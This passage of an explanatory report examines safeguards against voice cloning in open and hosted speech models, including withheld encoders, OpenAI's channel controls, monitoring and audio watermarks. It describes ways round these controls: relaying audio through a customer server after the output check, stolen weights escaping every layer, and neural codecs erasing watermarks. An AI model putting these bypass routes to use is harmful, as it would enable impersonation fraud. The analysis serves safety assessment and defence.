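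Microsoft removed the code 11 days later. It explains in the project's repository, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. The documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, has a notice about "widespread misuse" where the installation instructions used to be. Neither source describes the misuse, so it isn't clear whether Microsoft had found fraud, fake celebrity clips or something else.

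In December 2025 Microsoft still said the repository was disabled until it could be confident that out-of-scope use was no longer possible. By May 2026 it had dropped that condition and said only that it had removed the code. The later statement is more realistic, since Microsoft could hardly rule out misuse of a model that people had already downloaded.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft disabled downloads of the Large version but still offered the weights of the smaller one, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, in August 2026. The Large version appears to be the seven-billion-parameter model that scored 0.692 for similarity to the voice sample in Peng and colleagues' paper, compared with 0.548 for the smaller model. Microsoft therefore seems to have withdrawn the model that copies voices more closely. But outside developers had saved the code, and versions that accept voice samples still circulate.

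VibeVoice-Realtime followed on 3 December 2025. It reads text aloud in one voice and starts speaking after about 300 milliseconds, so a developer can use it as the last stage of a cascaded conversational system. Microsoft supplied the voices already encoded to reduce the risk of deepfakes and help the model start speaking quickly. Anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. Later that month, Microsoft added experimental voices in nine more languages and 11 English styles.

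Microsoft says in the model card that it removed the acoustic tokenizer so that users could not create voice embeddings on their own. Microsoft must mean the tokenizer's encoder, because the model still needs the decoder to produce sound.

The card also reports how well the model copies voices when it has a sample. On a standard set of English recordings, its speaker similarity was 0.695, compared with 0.643 for VALL-E 2, the successor to Microsoft's earlier cloning model. On a second set it scored 0.633, closer to the middle of the models compared. Whether an assessment finds that VibeVoice-Realtime can clone voices therefore depends on whether it covers the model itself or only the files Microsoft published, which don't allow cloning as supplied.

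Microsoft added three other safeguards. The system adds an inaudible watermark to every file, along with an audible statement that AI generated the speech. The terms of use forbid making live deepfake calls, interfering with the safeguards, and cloning a voice without explicit, recorded consent.

The audible statement helps listeners who have no software for detecting watermarks. But it would be tiresome in an assistant that speaks dozens of times in a conversation, so even honest developers have a reason to remove it. The terms don't physically prevent anything, and it is unclear how far a court would enforce the extra prohibitions, because Microsoft released the model under the MIT licence, which normally lets people modify software for any purpose.

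The French laboratory Kyutai, which developed Moshi, chose not to watermark its open text-to-speech model. Kyutai argues that users of open models can easily turn a watermark off. In its early experiments, the watermarks in existing speech systems also did not survive compression with its audio codec. Kyutai instead restricted cloning by supplying only voices it had already encoded.

### What other developers withheld

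Kyutai made the same choice five months before Microsoft. In May, Kyutai (2025) promised to provide access to its cloning model "in a controlled way". When it released Kyutai TTS in July, it withheld the component that encodes a ten-second voice sample and instead offered hundreds of voices from research collections. Kyutai says it did this to ensure that voices are cloned only with consent. It also invites people to donate their voices anonymously, which protects their privacy but could make it harder for them to prove later that a voice is theirs.

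In January 2026 Kyutai released a smaller model, Pocket TTS, which runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Kyutai says the model can clone the voice from any audio sample when people run it on their own machines. To download *pocket-tts*, users have to share their contact details and accept a ban on cloning without explicit and lawful consent. These conditions are similar to the tick boxes that Consumer Reports found at four cloning companies, although the contact details might help trace someone who gave real ones. Kyutai's newer model weakened whatever protection the July omission provided within six months of that omission.

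Mistral AI, another French developer, sells voice cloning through its hosted service but leaves it out of the downloadable version. *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) announced a text-to-speech model that can adapt to a voice from three seconds of audio. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that native speakers preferred the model's cloned voices to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons. With each company's standard voices, the figure was 58.3%.

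Mistral AI's public weights, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, come with 20 preset voices. vLLM is a program for running models, and its *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* explains that a request with a new voice sample fails because the public weights lack the encoder. Mistral describes the encoder and decoder as symmetric parts of a component with 300 million parameters. If the two are about the same size, Mistral withheld less than 4% of the full system's roughly 4.1 billion parameters.

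Mistral gave no safety reason in its announcement for keeping cloning on its hosted service, and it had a commercial one. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* points out that the licence restricts the weights to research and non-commercial use, while businesses can pay for the hosted service. The choice is still sensible for safety, because Mistral can close an account on the hosted service but can't recall downloaded weights.

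Other developers include voice cloning in their open releases. OpenBMB offers it in VoxCPM, with a warning about misuse in the documentation. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS also accepts reference recordings, and Wu and colleagues used it to produce 756 hours of dialogue for training CharDuplex. They gave each speaker a separate recording to keep the voice consistent, and regenerated any segment whose similarity to that recording was below 0.5. Research like this benefits from a large supply of distinct voices, which a release with 20 presets can't provide.

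| Open release | Date | Accepts a new voice sample as supplied? | Conditions or alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | July 2025 | No | Hundreds of stored voices |
| Microsoft VibeVoice-TTS | August 2025 | Yes | Official code removed in September 2025; smaller model's weights still available |
| Microsoft VibeVoice-Realtime | December 2025 | No | Stored voices; custom voices on request |
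| Kyutai Pocket TTS | January 2026 | Yes | Users share contact details and accept terms |
| Mistral Voxtral TTS | March 2026 | No | 20 presets; cloning on Mistral's hosted service |
| Alibaba Qwen3-TTS | 2026 | Yes | Takes a reference recording for each speaker |
| NVIDIA PersonaPlex | 2026 | Yes | Also takes a written role |

### Conversational models need an encoder to listen

All three releases that withheld the encoder only read text aloud, so they can work without it because they have no incoming sound to process. A model that takes speech as input needs an encoder, and in a design like Moshi's, the encoded audio retains the speaker's identity. Removing that encoder would leave the model unable to process the user's speech.

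The structure of CharDuplex avoids the problem. One encoder turns the user's speech into codes designed for recognising words, and the main network writes its reply as text. A separate module then speaks the text. A developer could publish such a system with stored voices and withhold whatever creates new ones, without affecting how well the system understands speech. The system would lack some of the advantages of a single network.

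A developer that plans to release its weights makes this choice long before the release. If the model uses the same encoder for listening and for setting its voice, separating the two functions later may require retraining much of the system.

### A partial barrier or a delay

Leaving out the encoder can hinder voice cloning without stopping everyone, because a casual impersonator would have to find another tool or do difficult technical work. Most people who download a speech model presumably want a voice for an app or a video, and the presets are enough for them. Microsoft's download figures are consistent with this. In July 2026, its collection page showed 649,000 downloads for VibeVoice-Realtime and 35,100 for the older model that accepts voice samples. But the newer model is also smaller and faster, and automated systems may account for many of the downloads, so the gap doesn't show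 that people had no interest in cloning.

The difficulty is that only one person has to do the technical work and share the result. Suppose N people are capable of restoring cloning to a model, and each has a probability p of doing so and publishing it within a year. If they act independently, the chance that the omission is still effective after a year is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If 500 people are capable of breaking the barrier and each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that it holds is about 0.7%. These numbers are invented, but the number of capable people probably rises with a model's popularity, so the barrier may fail soonest on the models that people most want to use.

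Little evidence exists on how long such barriers last. Microsoft's removal of the VibeVoice-TTS code failed almost immediately because other people already had it, but that case differs from never releasing a component. The official Voxtral weights still can't use a new voice sample, though a modified version that can may exist. NVIDIA needed only six hours of training to add cloning to Moshi, but it had a large set of suitable data and was working on a conversational model, so this figure isn't an estimate for the other releases.

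Even if a barrier held, people could still clone voices with other open models. In Peng and colleagues' tests, CosyVoice 2 and Sesame's CSM scored 0.68 and 0.685 for similarity to the sample, almost the same as the VibeVoice model that Microsoft disabled. As with OpenAI's restriction, the harm prevented depends on how many people would switch to another model.

Withholding the encoder also hurts people who need a particular voice. A patient who is losing the ability to speak could benefit greatly from a model that runs on their own device, because it would work without an internet connection and they would not have to send recordings to a company. To get a custom voice now, that patient has to ask Microsoft if they use VibeVoice-Realtime, or upload a sample to Mistral if they use Voxtral.

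Releasing only stored voices at first and withholding the encoder is probably worthwhile. The developer can publish the encoder later, as institutions adapt or better consent checks appear, but can't recover it once it is released, as Microsoft found within two weeks. Even if the barrier lasts only a few months, the developer can use that time to see how people use the model and who asks for custom voices.

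The developer should test the barrier before relying on it. It could give an outside team the files it intends to publish and ask them to restore cloning within a month and a fixed budget. If they succeed, it should publish the time and cost, but not the method. If they succeed in an afternoon, the developer should assume that the release includes cloning and decide whether to publish on that basis. It should also review its earlier releases, because leaving cloning out of VibeVoice-Realtime achieves much less while Microsoft uses the same page to offer a model that accepts voice samples.

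## Judging whether product controls contain the capability

A single model can have the same problem as Microsoft's two VibeVoice releases if its developer protects the app well but the phone service badly. Assessors should therefore first list every channel through which people can reach the model, then record which layers apply to each channel, who can switch them off, and what evidence shows that they work.

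### The channels for OpenAI's voice models

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's remaining risk of unauthorised voices as minimal, but it notes in the system card that its account of the risks focuses on the ChatGPT interface. GPT-Live also reaches people by several other routes. In the table below, "undisclosed" means that OpenAI doesn't give the information in its system cards for GPT-4o and GPT-Live or in its developer guides to custom voices and GPT-Live sessions.

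| Channel | Layers that apply | Who can switch them off | Evidence on voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app | Training, nine presets, live content checks, monitoring, watermark | OpenAI | Red teaming of the model alone, without counts. Use of a voice-matching check on GPT-Live: undisclosed |
| API with preset voices | Training, one voice per session, monitoring, watermark on supported audio | OpenAI; approved customers can keep their content out of the monitoring logs | Tests of this channel and use of a voice-matching check: undisclosed |
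| Telephone agents | As for the API | As for the API; a customer that relays the audio can also alter it | Undisclosed |
| Custom voices from a description | API layers, a ban on imitation, a limit of 100 voices | OpenAI | Enforcement of the ban and resemblance to real people: undisclosed |
| Custom voices from a recording | API layers, approval by OpenAI, consent recording, speaker match | OpenAI | Error rates of the speaker match: undisclosed |
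| Staff use | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Stolen or released weights | Training only | Anyone able to retrain the model | Resistance to retraining: undisclosed |

The telephone row has a weakness that better testing at OpenAI would not fix. OpenAI offers two ways to connect a call. With direct SIP, a standard method for internet calls, the phone provider exchanges audio with OpenAI. With a server audio bridge, the customer's own server receives the model's speech and passes it on. The customer could run voice-changing software on that server after an output check at OpenAI had approved the speech. Scammers need to place outgoing calls, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live partner integrations* lists Twilio and Telnyx as partners for these. A scammer could therefore combine GPT-Live's conversation with a voice cloned with another company's software, and OpenAI would have to catch this by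 monitoring accounts.

A channel with little traffic can still cause many of the failures. The expected number of conversations in which a wrong voice gets past the check is

Σ꜀ n꜀ · q꜀ · (1 − R꜀)

where n is the number of conversations on channel c, and q and R are the deviation rate and the check's catch rate, as before. Suppose the model deviates once in 1,000 conversations everywhere. An app with 10 million conversations and a check that catches 99% of deviations would miss 100. A phone service with 100,000 conversations and no check would also miss 100, although it has only 1% of the traffic.

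An outside assessor can fill some of the gaps in the table without OpenAI's help. API customers can store a session and download it as a stereo recording, with the user's audio in the left channel and the model's in the right. OpenAI also lets them start many sessions from one stored conversation, and suggests doing this for evaluations. A tester could store a conversation that stops just before a cough or an unfinished sentence, continue it several hundred times with the same audio, and compare the model's channel in each recording with the preset voice.

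To estimate a general rate, the tester would need separate conversations. At five cents a minute, 3,000 ten-minute conversations would cost $1,500 for the voice model, plus the cost of any text model behind it. Finding no deviations would put the rate below about 0.1%. The test would measure the model and OpenAI's checks together, because a customer can't turn those checks off.

The assessor needs OpenAI's cooperation to test the model alone. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but they point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. For a voice restriction, appropriate access should at least include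 a version of the model with the output check disabled and a list of the channels where the check normally runs.

### What a claim of minimal risk assumes

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a particular deployment of a system is acceptably safe. A claim of minimal remaining risk needs this kind of argument. OpenAI's argument for GPT-4o relies on training, an output check and its test results, as well as four assumptions about how the company runs the product.

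The most basic requirement is that the weights stay secure. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), an early account of how developers can let people use AI without releasing the model, distinguishes limits on how people use a system from controls that stop them modifying or reproducing it. A voice menu only limits use, so it gives OpenAI little protection if someone can copy the model and retrain it, as NVIDIA retrained Moshi. An assessor should ask who can copy the weights, whether the company would notice, and whether an outside team has tried to steal them.

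The second assumption is that every channel runs the output check. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-Live runs it on every channel, even within ChatGPT. It tells API developers how to monitor transcripts and hold speech back until their own software approves it. Those measures help an honest developer catch mistakes, but an assessor shouldn't count them as protection against misuse by the developer, who can leave them out.

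Updates also need new tests. OpenAI handles this well for cybersecurity in the GPT-Live card. It considers the risk from the voice models themselves highly constrained, partly because they can't run code, and commits to reassessing its safeguards before enabling additional tools. It makes no similar commitment for voices, although it has added phone calls and custom voices since the July tests.

Finally, somebody has to review the exceptions, because a customer that OpenAI approved last year may have a new owner, or a thief may be using its account. OpenAI doesn't allow custom voices to be created under zero data retention, in which it keeps none of a customer's content. It should therefore have a record of each voice, even if it keeps no recordings of how the customer uses it. Every few months, a reviewer could take a random sample of these voices, contact the speakers, and check that each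 voice is still being used as its speaker agreed.

If each of the four assumptions had an independent 95% chance of holding for a year, the chance that all four held would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. But the consequences of failure differ greatly. OpenAI could add a missing check to a phone service within days, but it could never be sure of recovering every copy of stolen weights. An assessor should therefore spend more effort on security than on an equally likely fault that the developer can repair.

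### What monitoring can find

Monitoring examines what people have already done with the model, which makes some misuse easier to recognise. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that investigating an account afterwards is much easier than building safety into a model. An analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes the attack itself is evidence of intent. A single call from a "grandson" who needs money might be a rehearsal for a play, but two hundred such calls to different numbers in an afternoon are almost certainly fraud.

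Judging whether product controls contain the capability depends on having records. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for API use for up to 30 days by default, and longer in some cases. The logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers. Eligible customers can have their content excluded, and speech generated with GPT-Live qualifies for zero data retention. OpenAI has to approve these customers, so they are probably less likely to be scammers, but if someone takes over one of their accounts, investigators will have fewer records to examine.

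OpenAI has been trying to reduce this conflict between privacy and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a test of Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* sets out plans to begin the rollout in September 2026 and publish a technical paper.

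A count of voice alarms for each account would suit such a system because OpenAI could receive the count without keeping the speech, but nobody could listen to the audio to confirm an alarm. If the fault is rare, most alarms may be false, so OpenAI would need to see an unusual number from one account before acting.

### What a watermark can prove

Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to supported GPT-Live audio from ChatGPT and the API. Two days later, an EU requirement to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form took effect, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. PPC Land reports that the accompanying code of practice requires at least two layers of marking for audio. OpenAI lists two layers for its images but only SynthID for audio, and says coverage can vary by product and model.

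OpenAI's checking service accepts audio files of up to 60 seconds. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that a positive result is evidence of a recognised watermark and sometimes includes the model and time of generation, but doesn't identify the account. A negative result doesn't rule out OpenAI as the source, since the watermark may have degraded or the audio may come from an older model.

Someone who receives a scam call would need a recording of it to check for the watermark. If the check finds one, an investigator would still need OpenAI's records to identify the customer, and OpenAI may have deleted them after 30 days or never kept them. Ordinary preset speech also carries the watermark, so finding it doesn't prove that the model imitated anyone. If a recording sounds like a politician and contains the watermark, OpenAI has good reason to investigate, but the customer may have changed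 the voice after receiving the audio.

Watermarks differ greatly in what they survive. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested two well-known watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark, and a new design. The test included neural codecs, the kind of compression program VALL-E is built on. The table gives the percentage of watermarked clips each detector found when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips, so a result near 1% is no better than chance.

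| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kbps | 100 | 100 | 87.2 |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 100 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Removal of sound above 4 kHz | 100 | 100 | 69.4 |
| DAC neural codec | 100 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| EnCodec neural codec, 6 kbps | 62.7 | 0.5 | 97.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer neural codec | 2.2 | 2.2 | 62.6 |
| Mimi neural codec | 1.3 | 0.2 | 83.6 |
| NanoCodec neural codec | 0.9 | 0.4 | 77.2 |
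| Three neural codecs in a row | 1.8 | 0.1 | 21.9 |

The two established watermarks easily survived ordinary compression and the loss of high frequencies, which is roughly what a traditional phone line does to speech. But one pass through some neural codecs, many of which are free to download, erased them almost completely. Juvela trained the new design to withstand Mimi and another codec, SNAC, which made it much more robust to codecs not used in training. After three codecs in a row, its detector still found the watermark in only about a fifth of clips.

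*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) found the same weakness in watermarks on speech from Moshi. Detectors initially detected nearly all the watermarks added after generation, but one more pass through Mimi, Moshi's own codec, removed almost all of them. A new design that adds the watermark during generation was still detected 80.7% of the time after eight passes. After eight passes through EnCodec, AudioSeal's detector flagged 82.3% of watermarked speech, but also 75.3% of unmarked speech. An assessor should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate alongside any claim that a watermark survives editing.

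*DuraMark* (2026) reports above 95% detection across the codecs and other processing it covers, so neural codecs may not remain such a serious problem. Speed changes are harder, and in *NeuMark* (2026) they caused difficulty for every method tested, including the paper's own. All these figures come from other watermarks, so they don't show how often SynthID survives in OpenAI's audio. OpenAI or Google could publish that rate for the same codecs, with the number of clips tested.

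A bank that wants to screen recordings can't yet rely on one detector for every company's watermark. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a general detector on six kinds of watermark and tested it on three others, using recordings in different languages and accents. The detector found only 9% of the watermarked clips in one test and 31% in the other, even though no one had tried to disguise them. The bank would have to send each recording to every company that offers a checking service, and it would still miss speech from open models whose users had turned the watermark off.

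### Does safety belong to the model or the system?

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes traditional engineering as "downstream" because it assesses a system where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model could do beyond any one application, such as producing harmful content or escaping human control. OpenAI's voice restriction depends largely on downstream controls, and people disagree about how much credit such controls deserve when the model still has the underlying capability.

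Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case for looking at the system. They point out that a phishing email can be an ordinary message asking someone to follow a link. The harm is in the linked website, which may never be part of the model's input. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

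Voice cloning fits this argument well. A doctor rebuilding a patient's voice and a fraudster copying a victim's could submit the same recording and the same text. The difference is whether the speaker consented, which a model can't determine from the recording. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception that a model could handle on its own, then changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell who has consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff, because it hinders legitimate users much less than a refusal to write emails would. Restricting products to preset voices is a similar tradeoff. OpenAI blocks cloning for nearly everyone and relies on people and paperwork to handle the exceptions.

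Shevlane argues that a hosted service can offer the safe part of a capability while withholding the rest, which supports this approach. One of his parallels is a Google face-recognition service limited to a list of celebrities. The underlying technique could presumably recognise other people, but customers can identify only those on the list. OpenAI's preset voices apply much the same idea to speech.

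The first reason to assess the retained capability is that most of the safeguards depend on the same servers. A thief who copies the weights escapes the menu, output check, monitoring and account rules all at once, even though they look like separate layers. Their success in normal use provides little evidence about what would happen after a theft. The company can also weaken its own restriction by adding a new channel or customer option, perhaps for good commercial reasons, while people continue to rely on an old assessment. If a capability could do great harm, an assessor should try to find out how much before a theft or product change occurs.

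In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe says he thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. OpenAI's practice is also mixed. It relied on a system-level check for GPT-4o's voices, but its safety advisers judged whether GPT-Live, without its more capable text models, could plausibly reach a "High" level of biological, cyber or self-improvement capability.

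The two kinds of assessment answer different parts of one calculation. If F is the chance that the safeguards fail completely, H₁ the expected harm while they work, and H₂ the expected harm once they have failed, the total is

(1 − F) · H₁ + F · H₂

Testing the finished product helps to estimate H₁, including the occasional voice that gets past the check, and testing the model without safeguards helps to estimate H₂. Neither kind of test can replace the other. Estimating F requires evidence about security and management, which speech tests won't provide.

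For H₂, the assessor should count only the harm that stolen weights would add to what criminals can already do, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. People can already download PersonaPlex and other models that clone voices, although a stolen copy of GPT-Live might be more fluent and harder to recognise as a machine. H₂ is therefore probably modest, and relying on product controls is reasonable for voices at present. For a capability that no other model offers, H₂ could be so large that even a 1% chance of failure would outweigh everything the product tests could measure.

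### Conditions for using the method elsewhere

Preset voices suit this kind of restriction partly because the list of permitted voices is short. GPT-Live can say almost anything, but each session has only one approved voice. Custom voices make the list much longer, but the check still has to match only one voice per session, as long as it loads the right reference.

It also helps that software can use an embedding to measure whether a voice has moved away from the preset, without any information about the user's motives. The measurement is imperfect, and a good impression that relies on accent and rhythm may pass it. Still, two engineers with the same recordings and threshold would get the same result, and they could ask listeners whether the threshold was sensible.

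To contain a capability this way, the developer also has to see all the output, which is only partly possible for voices. OpenAI generates all of GPT-Live's speech on its own servers, so it can check everything the service produces. But it can't see what a telephone customer does to the audio afterwards, and it wouldn't see the output of a stolen model.

Mistakes also tend to do little harm, since most users don't need cloning and a few words in the wrong voice are of limited use to a scammer.

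Hazardous technical advice, such as help with making a pathogen, lacks nearly all of these features. Nobody can write a short list of permitted answers about biology. There is also no reference answer for software to compare outputs with, because the same instructions for growing cells may help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most of the questions such an attacker would ask concern synthetic biology in general. To reliably avoid helping, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions, which would be a serious loss to medicine.

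The developer doesn't see enough to judge this either. Someone can ask one company's model about equipment and another's about growing cells, then combine the answers in a laboratory neither company knows about. A short failure may also give them what they need, because a correct instruction remains useful after the system ends the call.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Models have improved greatly since then, so their estimate of the marginal risk may be out of date, but their point about missing context still holds. OpenAI now applies special biological safeguards to its flagship models, and these also apply when GPT-Live passes a question to one of them. Automated monitors may also interrupt or end a harmful conversation, and OpenAI can take action against the account. These controls depend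 on judging meaning and intent, which is much less certain than comparing a voice with a recording.

A preset-style check may work better further along the chain. Shevlane also draws a parallel with the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA receives an exact sequence and can compare it with known dangerous ones before shipping. Because the company's list contains forbidden sequences rather than permitted ones, the check can miss a new threat. But the company can measure how closely sequences match and sees the whole order, whereas a chatbot's developer may see only a few innocent-looking questions.
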